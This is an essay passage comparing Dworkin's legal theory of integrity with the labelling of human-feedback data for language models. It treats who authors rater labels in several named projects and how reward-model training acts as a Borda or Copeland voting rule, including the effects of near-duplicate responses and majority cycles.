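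Dworkin argues for integrity, the demand that a state act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (Waldron, 2019) traces the idea to personal morality. People often admire someone who lives by her convictions even if they reject those convictions, and Dworkin asks for the same consistency from the community, which he treats as a moral agent. Judges applying integrity assume that a single author, the community personified, created everyone's legal rights and duties.

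As Waldron points out, the comparison with personal character doesn't explain why consistency matters in politics. Dworkin's better argument concerns equality. A government should make just laws, and it should also extend whatever scheme it adopts to everyone. The mother may have no moral right to a law that compensates emotional injury. But if the law compensates others on a principle that also covers her, a court that turns her away treats her as less than their equal.

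This duty applies to courts, but a legislature can still abolish compensation for everyone. If the laws are wicked, as the American laws on fugitive slaves were, a judge may conclude that nobody has a right to equal benefit from them.

### Checkerboard laws

Dworkin thinks people already value integrity, and his main evidence is their reaction to strange compromises he calls checkerboard laws. Crowe quotes one example in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*. If a country were evenly divided over abortion, Parliament could ban it only for women born in even years. In another example, Alabama could forbid racial discrimination on buses but allow it in restaurants.

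Such a law gives each side its share of influence, and each side should think the law produces fewer injustices than total victory for the other side would. Yet most people would reject the abortion law immediately. Dworkin explains this by arguing that the state would have to endorse a principle to justify half of the law and reject the same principle to justify the rest, so no single author could believe in both halves.

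Marmor's simpler explanation, in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (2004), is that the abortion law is bad because there is no good reason to treat women differently according to their year of birth. Voting laws also need an arbitrary cut-off date, but there is a good reason to have one. Dworkin replies that the line in the abortion law has a purpose too, since it reduces the number of injustices.

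Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, argues that this reply treats justice as a quantity to maximise. The same reasoning could justify convicting an innocent person to prevent more injustices. Someone who believes in individual rights, as Dworkin does, already has a reason based on justice to reject that reasoning, so they do not need a separate value called integrity.

Crowe offers another explanation for why people expect laws to be coherent. They may think the legal system serves certain basic principles, in which case coherence would be useful but not valuable in itself. Similarly, someone who drafts a policy for a political party should make it consistent with the party's platform, but only because the aim is to serve that platform.

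The abortion example therefore proves less than Dworkin needs. Real legislatures are more likely to pass something like the Alabama law, but the reaction to it is less clear. An opponent of segregation might well accept desegregated buses and campaign to desegregate restaurants later. She would think the law incomplete but might not think it was wrong to pass it.

### Why a novel?

Waldron asks why law should resemble a chain novel instead of a collection of short stories, and complains that lawyers who borrow Dworkin's image rarely consider this. The reason for unity has to come from the argument for integrity, not from the image. Waldron admires that argument but finds it full of gaps.

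Dworkin argues that a state can use force legitimately only if its citizens have some obligation to obey. In his view, they have this obligation only if they form a real community, which requires them to accept duties to each other that go beyond a fixed list of rules. Accepting such duties means treating the principles behind past decisions as binding in new cases, which he calls integrity.

Waldron counts about a dozen such steps, all necessary conditions. So even if every step holds, a state could have integrity and still lack legitimacy. Some steps also rely on ruling out rival theories of why people should obey the law. Westmoreland defends one of those theories, which holds that people who benefit from others' obedience owe them the same in return.

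Dworkin never repaired the argument. According to Waldron, he wrote in 2006 that the argument was only one way to connect integrity with the rule of law, and his last major work of philosophy, *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), barely mentions political integrity. Waldron also sees no explanation of why equality requires judges to stay consistent with past mistakes, when they could adopt better principles and apply those to everyone from now on.

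The telephone case gives a partial answer. If the court decided the case afresh, the mother could end up worse off than relatives whom the courts have already compensated. But Dworkin allows a legislature to do the same to the next claimant by passing a new statute. His view depends on courts having a different job from legislatures, and he admitted in the 1982 essay that this division needed more argument than he could give there.

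The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1992) attacks the demand for unity more directly in *The Relevance of Coherence*, where he doubts that coherence should have so large a role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his position, politics influences both legislation and court decisions, so nobody should expect the settled law to be very coherent. He also asks why a judge should ever give up the morally best decision the law allows in order to make the law more coherent. The one good reason he sees is that courts can change the law only one case at a time, so a bold decision may leave a field with rules that work against each other. But this reason supports coherence within a field such as accident law, not across the whole legal system.

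Marmor argues that politics makes the law less coherent, and that this is often a good thing. Legislatures and agencies have different goals, rival parties bargain, and new governments leave most of their predecessors' laws in place. A new majority that repealed everything its opponents had achieved would show contempt for its opponents' voters. In a society whose members reasonably disagree about morality, a perfectly coherent body of law would mean that one side had won everything.

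Dworkin replies that principles can conflict without contradicting each other. A person can care about both jobs and the environment, and so can an imagined author. He also asks judges to see the law as coherent only as far as possible. If critics say that this lets judges override elected lawmakers, he answers that in most hard cases the legislature has not clearly decided the question, so a judge must use some judgment of her own anyway.

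These replies don't show that legislators should aim for coherence. Marmor seems right on that question, but he acknowledges that judges may have separate reasons to seek coherence. The mother's complaint is one, because it doesn't matter to her whether a philosopher or a backroom deal produced the rule that compensated the father at the window. She needs only consistency among accident cases, though. Raz's local coherence would give her that, and would make the law more like Waldron's collection of stories, each consistent in itself.

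### Does fit restrain the judge?

A further worry is that judges can find whatever they like in the record. To show what a complete interpretation would involve, Dworkin invented Hercules, a superhuman judge who can justify an entire legal system at once. Westmoreland argues that in cases about constitutional rights, nothing in legal history prevents Hercules from doing what he thinks is just. He doesn't have to follow what the Constitution's framers thought they were doing. His interpretation has to fit what officials did more than what they said, and his own principles shape how he describes what they did. According to Addis (1988) in *The Empire Strikes Back*, the critical legal studies movement makes the broader charge that lawyers can manipulate legal doctrines so freely that no doctrine compels a particular result.

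Dworkin imagines a judge who believes that majority rule is tyranny and that a statute should count only if two-thirds of the legislature voted for it. In good faith, the judge sets a very low threshold of fit and treats every enforcement of a statute that passed more narrowly as a mistake. Dworkin concedes that his method doesn't rule this out, but he says no method can. A judge who promises to follow only established conventions must still decide what the conventions are, and he may have mad opinions about that too. Protection against such judges has to come from appointments, appeals and removal from office.

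This is a fair answer about mad judges, but it does less to address disagreement between sensible ones. In the four accident cases, the test of fit ruled out the no-recovery principle, which does restrain a judge who favours it. Two other principles passed, and the choice between them depended on the judge's values. More principles pass when past decisions conflict, so judges have more freedom the more their predecessors disagreed.

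The legal philosopher John Finnis doubts that a best answer exists in such cases, because fit and justice have no common measure. One principle might explain nine decisions out of ten and be slightly unjust, while another explains seven and is entirely just. Without a common measure, nobody can say whether the second principle's greater justice makes up for explaining two fewer decisions. Dworkin replies that he never promised an "algorithm for the courtroom", and that judges who begin with the same general approach may still reach different verdicts.

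Dworkin insists, however, that an answer can be right even if nobody can prove it to everyone else. Some questions may have no best answer. Whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins is probably one, because neither answer makes *Hamlet* a better play. But someone has to argue for that conclusion by interpreting the play, and disagreement among critics is not enough to establish it. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that one judge can be right and another wrong, but it doesn't help the losing party check which judge is right.

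### How much the interpreter contributes

A judge who imagines a generic author has the least room to apply their own values, because they mainly ask how readers would understand the words. A judge who imagines a reasonable legislator has more, because they must also decide which aims are sensible.

Dworkin's idea of a single author allows the most judgment. The judge uses her own political morality to choose among principles. That morality also affects how much of the record a principle must explain and which decisions she may dismiss as mistakes.

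The order is only approximate. Barak's version of the reasonable author, who shares the legal system's basic values, comes close to Dworkin's. Dworkin's judge is still less free than an instrumentalist, who doesn't think past decisions give the mother on the telephone any right to win and so doesn't need to imagine an author.

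## Is there already a real author behind the labels?

Dworkin's judge has to imagine a single author for accident law because nobody was ever in charge of it. But raters work for a developer, which hires them, writes their instructions and can stop using them if it dislikes their work. If raters are all trying to apply the developer's view, the developer is already the real author of the labels, and there is no point in imagining another.

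Doerfler denied that Congress shares an intention about what its laws mean, because its members never delegate that decision to anyone. Raters, however, may well have let the developer decide what their labels mean. Whether they did depends on the job the developer gave them, and developers have given raters quite different jobs.

### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne calls the simplest job a rater can have "extension." The developer's staff can't judge thousands of responses themselves, so raters do it for them and try to answer as the staff would. This makes the developer the real author behind the labels. On the pet question, a rater should choose whichever response the developer would prefer. If three raters choose the refusal and one chooses the list, at least one of them has misjudged the developer's preference, and the developer can overrule the mistaken labels.

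Raters can also provide evidence, sometimes about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine. Nobody's intention makes a dose correct, so there is no author to find, and a split means that some raters are wrong. At other times the evidence is about what a community thinks, such as whether certain song lyrics are offensive, and a split is part of the answer. If a quarter of the community accepts a light smack, about one rater in four should choose the list, and a developer that keeps only the majority label discards information it wanted. The nearest thing to an author here is the community, which has a range of opinions rather than a single view.

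Raters can instead have authority, which means that their choice counts because of who they are, even if no outside standard makes it correct. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority. A group could acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to accept its decisions. The raters as a body would then be the author of the labels, in whatever sense a legislature is the author of its laws. A three-to-one split would be a vote, and whether the majority should simply win would be a question about fairness.

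Some of these jobs conflict. A developer that wants extension should compare labels with its own answers and drop raters who diverge, but doing so would ruin an opinion survey and destroy the independence that a representative body needs. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because jurors are chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but Coyne allows an exception when the developer wants its model to follow community standards, since a rater can then carry out the developer's wish by reporting what the community thinks.

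### OpenAI's contractors

The best-documented projects date from 2022, and their developers have changed their methods since. For one of them, InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say the model follows the preferences of those contractors, of the customers who supplied most of the prompts, and of the researchers themselves, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

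The researchers also had candidates rank responses and flag sensitive text, then compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Coyne reads the project as extension, which seems right overall.

OpenAI's instructions to its contractors did not always match what its researchers ultimately wanted. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training labels, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said these were what they "really care about". The researchers had postponed the difficult question of when a model should refuse. Someone who read the training labels as a full statement of OpenAI's values would therefore get its priorities wrong, even though OpenAI was the labels' real author.

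Contractors also had to infer what the user wanted, usually without knowing why the user had asked. This looks like Coyne's exception, with the user in place of the community. The exception may also justify a screening question that Coyne criticises, in which OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Coyne thinks this question belongs to the evidence model and clashes with the rest of the screening. But Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. If that was the developer's own aim, the question fits the extension model well enough.

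The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they were all aiming at the same answer and made independent mistakes, each would need to be right about 84% of the time to agree that often, ignoring ties (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). So the agreement rate is compatible with a single real author whom raters sometimes misread.

This consensus doesn't show that the author was OpenAI, though. A second group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time, so screening for agreement with the researchers probably explains little of the consensus. The instructions may explain it, or the contractors may have had similar tastes.

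The developer also may not have had one view to extend. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier project on summarising text in which the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A company can handle such disagreement better than Congress can, because its staff accept that whoever approves the instructions speaks for the company. But the company may have no view on cases that the instructions and the chat room never covered.

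### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", rather than trying to define the words. Raters held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers selected raters for the sophistication and variety of these conversations, without checking whether they agreed with anyone.

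When Bai and colleagues later compared some labels with their own judgments, they found about 63% agreement. If the raters' job had been to extend the researchers' views, more than a third of those labels would have been wrong, but the researchers did not treat them as errors. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller, more intensively checked collection.

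Coyne classes this as evidence, but it is odd evidence. A crowd is wise only when its members are estimating the same thing, and these raters could each decide what "helpful" meant. The crowd was also small, and at one stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The raters also lacked authority in Coyne's sense, since Anthropic had recruited them from two online job platforms and kept the ones whose conversations it liked.

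Anthropic settled some questions itself. In one example from its longer instructions, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The model had no access to prices, so raters were never to reward a response that quoted $317. In another example, a response about introducing a dog to a cat cites the expertise of "my son Cody". Anthropic told raters this was dishonest because an AI has no son. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with about 30 regular raters on Slack, where one message suggested counting factual errors as harmful.

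So a rater who rejected the invented fare was applying Anthropic's rule, but one who had to choose between two honest, polite answers about abortion probably had only her own opinion to go on. Coyne regards the Slack channel as a minor inconsistency, because it diluted the raters' independent judgment. The channel also means that the same rater could act as Anthropic's delegate at one turn of a conversation and speak for herself at the next.

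### More recent projects

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset to train reward models. It has about 40,000 response pairs and over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge code, which suggests that their labels are evidence about facts. But NVIDIA also told the code raters to check for enough comments and an established coding style, and applying those criteria is closer to extending a house style.

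Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the rest. If even those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Otherwise it averaged the three labels and rounded the result.

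Suppose five raters gave the pet question labels of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The filtering drops the last two labels and averages the others to −1.67, which rounds to −2, so a three-to-two split becomes a clear preference for the refusal. If four raters had split evenly, with two at −2 and two at 2, the filtering would have removed the pair. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished collection (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute this partly to the filtering. The remaining labels look much more like one person's work than the ones NVIDIA collected, even though the filtering didn't change what any rater intended.

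NVIDIA's contractors may also have influenced the labels. Raters managed by one contractor, Scale AI, tended to give firm judgments of −2 or 2, while those managed by another, Translated, mostly gave scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, though the two groups also worked on different prompts.

Other projects ask people for their own preferences. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to contested questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published criteria from the same group for a good response, many of which conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

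Hitzig and colleagues then used language models and human reviewers to cut each prompt's list to at most four popular, compatible criteria. When people ranked new responses, scores from these short lists matched the crowd's combined order on 76% of pairs, and scores from the full lists matched it on 75%. Perhaps no participant would have chosen exactly those criteria. The project scored finished responses and did not train a reward model, but its short lists come close to deliberately writing down the opinions of an imagined single author.

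For many commercial systems, outsiders can't tell which job raters had. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found that Google's reports on its Gemini models did not explain how it trained or screened raters.

### Where the developer is the author

When a developer tells raters to apply its view and they try to do so, the labels have a real author, so there is no need to imagine one. InstructGPT mostly fits this description, as does Anthropic's rule about invented fares. If a label on such a point is disputed, someone can ask the developer what it meant, which nobody could do with Congress in *King v. Burwell*.

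When raters answer for themselves, no one is the author of the whole set of labels. A traveller who lets one friend pick her destination intends to go wherever that friend chooses. If she asks 20 friends and they name eight different cities, she doesn't yet have a destination. She could adopt a formula for combining their answers, but then her only settled intention is to follow the formula. Similarly, a developer that trains on whatever labels come in intends to use the resulting scores, much as Congress intends to enact a text, without thereby taking a view on questions such as whether anyone should smack a dog.

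Vague instructions make it hard to tell which situation applies. An instruction to prefer the "harmless" response could refer to company policy, community standards or the rater's own sense of harm. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, where one dataset mixes attempts to please the developer, attempts to report something independent, and personal decisions.

The three raters who choose the refusal on the pet question might illustrate all of these. One thinks the company would want it, another expects most people to dislike the list, and the third is personally opposed to hitting animals. The fourth rater chooses the list because he thinks a light smack does no harm. The vote is three to one, but the raters were not all answering the same question, and the labels don't record which one each rater had in mind.

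Coyne's example of a vague instruction is OpenAI's request to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That wording comes from the instructions for final evaluations, so it is weak evidence about the labels that trained InstructGPT's reward model. Coyne also suggests that fragmentation partly explains why raters agree so little. This is plausible, but Coyne acknowledges that researchers still need to test how instructions change the way raters approach the task.

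Some labels may not come from any of the three jobs. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled preference to report. They found that removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, the averages should have moved much less.

Coyne recommends separating the questions. A developer could set the chatbot's tone, ask qualified people about medicine, survey the public about offensive lyrics, and let a representative panel decide when a chatbot should take sides in politics. This would make it much clearer who, if anyone, is the author of each kind of label. Somebody would still have to decide how much each kind counts when they conflict.

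### Raters are not legislators

These projects don't reach the ideal of Coyne's "mini-legislature". OpenAI's consultation of a thousand people came closest, but OpenAI adopted only some of the resulting proposals for its Model Spec (its written guide to how its models should behave), deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence, because OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by the results.

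Even a representative panel of raters with binding powers would differ from a legislature, because raters never vote on the scores their labels produce. They usually don't debate, and often they don't judge the same pair. To save money, OpenAI collected most InstructGPT comparisons from only one contractor each. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so one person's ranking could supply as many as 36 comparisons.

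Raters also have little control over the options they compare, because they choose among responses that a model has already written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no label can record the first group's preference. Across 21 models, a set of four responses included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

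Raters usually cannot change the responses they are given, whereas a legislator facing four unsatisfactory bills could propose an amendment. Anthropic let some raters edit a response, but this affected less than a tenth of the data from one phase of its project. Whoever chooses the candidate responses therefore has some of the power that Shepsle attributed to whoever sets the order of votes.

Legislators at least share an intention to enact the text in front of them, whereas raters have no common text. Unless raters are following the developer's instructions on the point at issue, the only intention we can safely attribute to all of them is to do a job and get paid.

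### Are labels more like precedents?

Labels look more like court decisions than like a statute. Different people make them at different times, and each concerns one case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) draws on two legal theorists to explain how such decisions give content to vague words. H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide about bicycles, prams and an ambulance, and each decision makes the next one easier to predict. Cass Sunstein added that people can agree on a result while disagreeing about the reasons.

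Caputo wants to use these ideas to clarify written principles for AI, but they also describe labels well. "Choose the more helpful response" is as vague as Hart's rule, and the labels show what it meant in thousands of cases. Two raters can also reject the list of punishments for incompatible reasons, one because she believes animals have rights and the other because she thinks punishment doesn't work.

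If this is right, the generic author Doerfler imagines behind a single statute is a poor model for someone reading labels. Dworkin's author is a better model, because her work consists of many people's decisions.

The comparison with precedent has limits. Judges read earlier decisions and try to follow or distinguish them, as Dworkin's novelists read the chapters they have received, but raters normally don't see anyone else's labels. Judges also usually explain their decisions, while a typical label comes with no reasons, although NVIDIA required a sentence or two of explanation. Higher courts correct lower ones, whereas Anthropic gave every comparison it kept the same weight, including those its own researchers would have decided the other way.

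A jury's verdict may be the closest match to the labels, though jurors, unlike raters, talk to each other. A jury decides one case, gives no reasons and has no duty to agree with other juries. Courts don't treat its verdict as a precedent, partly because a result without reasons gives the next court little to follow. A developer that trains a reward model on labels does treat them as precedents, since it uses them to score responses no rater has seen. The raters didn't try to be consistent with each other, so any consistency in the scores must come from the developer's instructions, tastes the raters happen to share, or the training.

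## What single ranking does training make out of raters who disagree?

Raters who never see each other's labels have no reason to be consistent with each other, but a reward model's scores always form one consistent ranking. Much of that consistency comes from the training method's assumption that one person produced all the labels. As Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, training finds the hypothetical person who would have been most likely to produce them, if that person's choices varied as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. When 60% of raters firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other, training therefore treats the split as one person wavering between the two.

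In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The rater's identity is the obvious example. The rater's instructions can be another, since Anthropic's public dataset combines labels from raters asked to prefer helpful responses with labels from raters asked to prefer harmless ones. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adds that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. If the prompt doesn't reveal this, raters have to guess, and those who guess differently appear to have different preferences.

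With only two responses, one imagined person who wavers between them can reproduce the raters' split exactly. With three, she may not be able to, because her odds have to multiply and the raters' combined odds need not. If she favours the first response over the second by 2 to 1, and the second over the third by 3 to 1, she must favour the first over the third by 6 to 1.

### Five raters and three responses

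This time, the pet question has three possible responses. Response A refuses to discuss physical discipline. Response B advises against it but says that a light tap does little harm. Response C lists punishments.

Three of the five raters oppose hitting pets and rank the responses A > B > C. The other two want practical advice and find the flat refusal useless, so they rank them B > C > A. (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of rankings in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colours instead of pet advice.)

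Suppose every rater judges every pair, and training can give each response any score. Only the differences between scores matter, so A's score can be fixed at 0. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The table compares the raters with the person these scores describe.

| Choice | Raters who make it | How often the imagined chooser makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
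| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

None of the five raters holds the resulting ranking, B > A > C. It puts B above A, although three of the five prefer A. The imagined chooser would also pick C over B more than one time in six, which none of the raters would ever do.

All five raters choose B over C, so B has to score well above C. But two of them choose C over A, so the loss grows if A scores too far above C. Together, these labels put B above A, even though three of the five raters choose A over B. Scoring A at least as high as B would fit the 15 labels only slightly worse, with a loss of 8.47 at best instead of about 8.39.

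### Why the compromise wins

The result follows from a general rule that training ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores if it can give every response its own score and has unlimited labels. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in their survey, takes a few lines. Fix one prompt. Let D(z) be the proportion of sampled candidates that are response z, and let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. A response that meets itself counts as half a win. The loss is then

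L = −Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero:

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0

where the sum now runs over z. Dividing by D(y) and rearranging gives

Σ D(z) · P(y, z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is how often the imagined chooser would prefer y to a random candidate. Because σ is increasing, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

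In the example, A's shares against B and C add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The imagined chooser's shares have the same totals: 0.42 + 0.78 for A, 0.58 + 0.82 for B, and 0.22 + 0.18 for C. But the fitted shares for each pair are off by about 18 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared, and adds a small penalty on large scores. The penalty matters when, for example, everyone prefers one of two responses, because without it the best-fitting gap between their scores would be infinite.

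Developers rarely think of this as picking a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training can apply Borda even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The theorem describes an ideal case, but in a real reward model all the scores depend on shared parameters and on the base model. The ranking therefore matches Borda only approximately, and the model can misrank a pair on which every rater agrees.

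### Is B the right answer?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard results like this as a defect because they think any alignment method should return an option that a majority ranks first. Here, three of the five raters rank response A first.

One argument for B is that no rater ranks it last, whereas two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which seems a reasonable aim for a chatbot with millions of users. They also report the standard complaint that Borda rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

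The two methods give different results because Borda counts the fact that two raters put A below even the list of punishments, while majority rule ignores it when comparing A with B. Borda in effect treats the number of responses between two options as a sign of how strongly a rater feels. That is a poor measure of feeling, since it depends on which other responses are available.

The Borda score also differs from an average of how much each response matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Their preference is mild, but they outnumber the students who can't afford college without the grant, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

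Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with just two raters and two responses, no method can reliably recover the raters' average scores, even from unlimited comparisons. A rater who scores one response 10 points above the other chooses it more than 99.99% of the time. A rater with a gap of 20 points chooses it almost equally often, though her preference is twice as strong on the same scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. In traditional Borda voting, with two points for first place and one for second, the five raters give B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. If the three who favour A pretended to rank B last, A would still have 6 points, but C would have 5 and B only 4, so A, the refusal they wanted, would win. This seems a minor risk with paid raters who judge a few pairs each and never learn the totals, but it is more serious for a public consultation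 on a contested topic.

### What changes with majority labels?

Many developers remove the disagreement between raters before training starts. According to Halpern and colleagues, several prominent projects kept only the majority's label for each pair and treated the minority's labels as noise.

In the example, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. The Borda theorem still applies to these new labels, but each contest is now worth one or zero, so a response's score depends on how many contests it wins. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, which gives A > B > C.

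Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that if one response beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), training on majority labels always gives it the top score. Here that response is A. But a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote, so the scores would be the same if the two dissenters had agreed with the other three about everything.

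Xiao and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training usually follows the Copeland rule already, because most datasets have only one label per pair, and a single label, like a majority verdict, is always one or zero. They think this may explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. It may also explain why *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training to picking Copeland winners, while Siththaranjan and colleagues find that it follows the Borda rule.

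The guarantee from Xiao and colleagues is mathematically sound, but it covers only finding the winner in the labels, which may not be the winner among the raters. Among the five raters, A beats B and C by one vote each. For each pair, suppose we pick one of the five raters at random to label it. A has a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance of beating both B and C. B always beats C and has a 40% chance of beating A, so B is the overall winner in the labels 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no overall winner. B is therefore more likely than A to win in the labels, even though A wins among the raters.

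The result is different again if one person judges all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors mostly did for InstructGPT. The labels for that prompt then follow one real rater's ranking, which is A > B > C with probability 60% and B > C > A with probability 40%. But a reward model learns from thousands of prompts, many of them alike. If different raters judge the responses to similar prompts, the training data as a whole will again contain disagreements, and the scores will probably move back towards those of a Borda count.

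### Who chooses the alternatives?

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Without C, the fit would put A above B, because three of the five raters prefer A. Adding C reverses the order, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B or ranks C first.

The frequency of C matters too. Let c be the proportion of sampled candidates that are C. When the opponent is A or B, A's expected share of wins is 0.1 higher than B's. (Against B, for instance, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.5 for meeting itself.) When the opponent is C, A's share is 0.4 lower, because only 60% of raters prefer A to C while everyone prefers B. A's overall lead is therefore

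0.1 · (1 − c) − 0.4 · c = 0.1 − 0.5c

This is positive when C makes up less than a fifth of the candidates (c < 1/5). A then overtakes B, however the remaining candidates are split between A and B.

So paraphrases can change which answer wins. Suppose a language model writes four versions of the refusal, four of the compromise and one list of punishments. The refusal scores highest. If the model adds two slightly reworded versions of the list, lists go from one candidate in nine to three in eleven, and the compromise wins even though the raters' views haven't changed.

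Language models tend to write the same few answers in many forms, as Halpern and colleagues observe. Procaccia and colleagues tested how such near-copies affect a reward model's scores, using the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art came first.

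They propose a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weights each response by how much of the space is nearer to it than to any other response. A near-copy therefore takes weight mostly from the response it copies. In the Paris experiment, adding the copies hardly changed the corrected scores.

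This was one prompt with simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions of Paris might not fall so neatly into types. They draw no conclusion about how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

The correction also doesn't determine whether A or B should win. B wins if refusals, compromises and lists each occupy a third of the space of possible answers, but A wins if lists occupy a tenth. Someone other than the raters has to decide which texts count as similar and how large that space is. This is still better than letting the result depend on how often a model repeats itself.

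### When majorities go round in a circle

Majority labels avoid this dependence in the pet example, because the majority between A and B stays the same whatever else is on offer and the majorities happen to form a ranking. But majorities of raters, like majorities of legislators, can also form a cycle.

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses X > Y > Z, a third rank them Y > Z > X, and a third rank them Z > X > Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Any single scale must reverse at least one of these majority preferences or give some responses equal scores.

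Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cycles are the only obstacle. If there are no ties or cycles, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that descend in that order represent them.

If all three pairs appear equally often in the training data, each response wins half its comparisons and the scores are equal. The imagined chooser is then indifferent between them, although every rater has a firm ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that in practice randomness in training would probably lift one response slightly above the others, and the chatbot would learn to favour it for no good reason.

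Uneven sampling has a larger effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a dataset that leaves out one of the pairs. Without any comparison of X and Z, the fit puts X above Y and Y above Z, each by a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. It therefore predicts that X would beat Z 80% of the time, although two thirds of raters prefer Z. Leaving out the comparison of X and Y instead puts Y first. This is Shepsle's point about the order of votes in a legislature, except that whoever chooses the comparisons may not know that they are influencing the result.

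When the groups differ in size, the Borda ranking can contradict more majorities than necessary. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters, in the order given above, the Borda ranking is Y > X > Z. This contradicts both the 65% who prefer X to Y and the 60% who prefer Z to X. The ranking X > Y > Z would contradict only the 60%.

How common are cycles? With three raters and three responses, if every ranking is equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations form a cycle, or about 6%. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, even with only three raters. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this as an effect of adding raters, but the theorem is about adding responses.)

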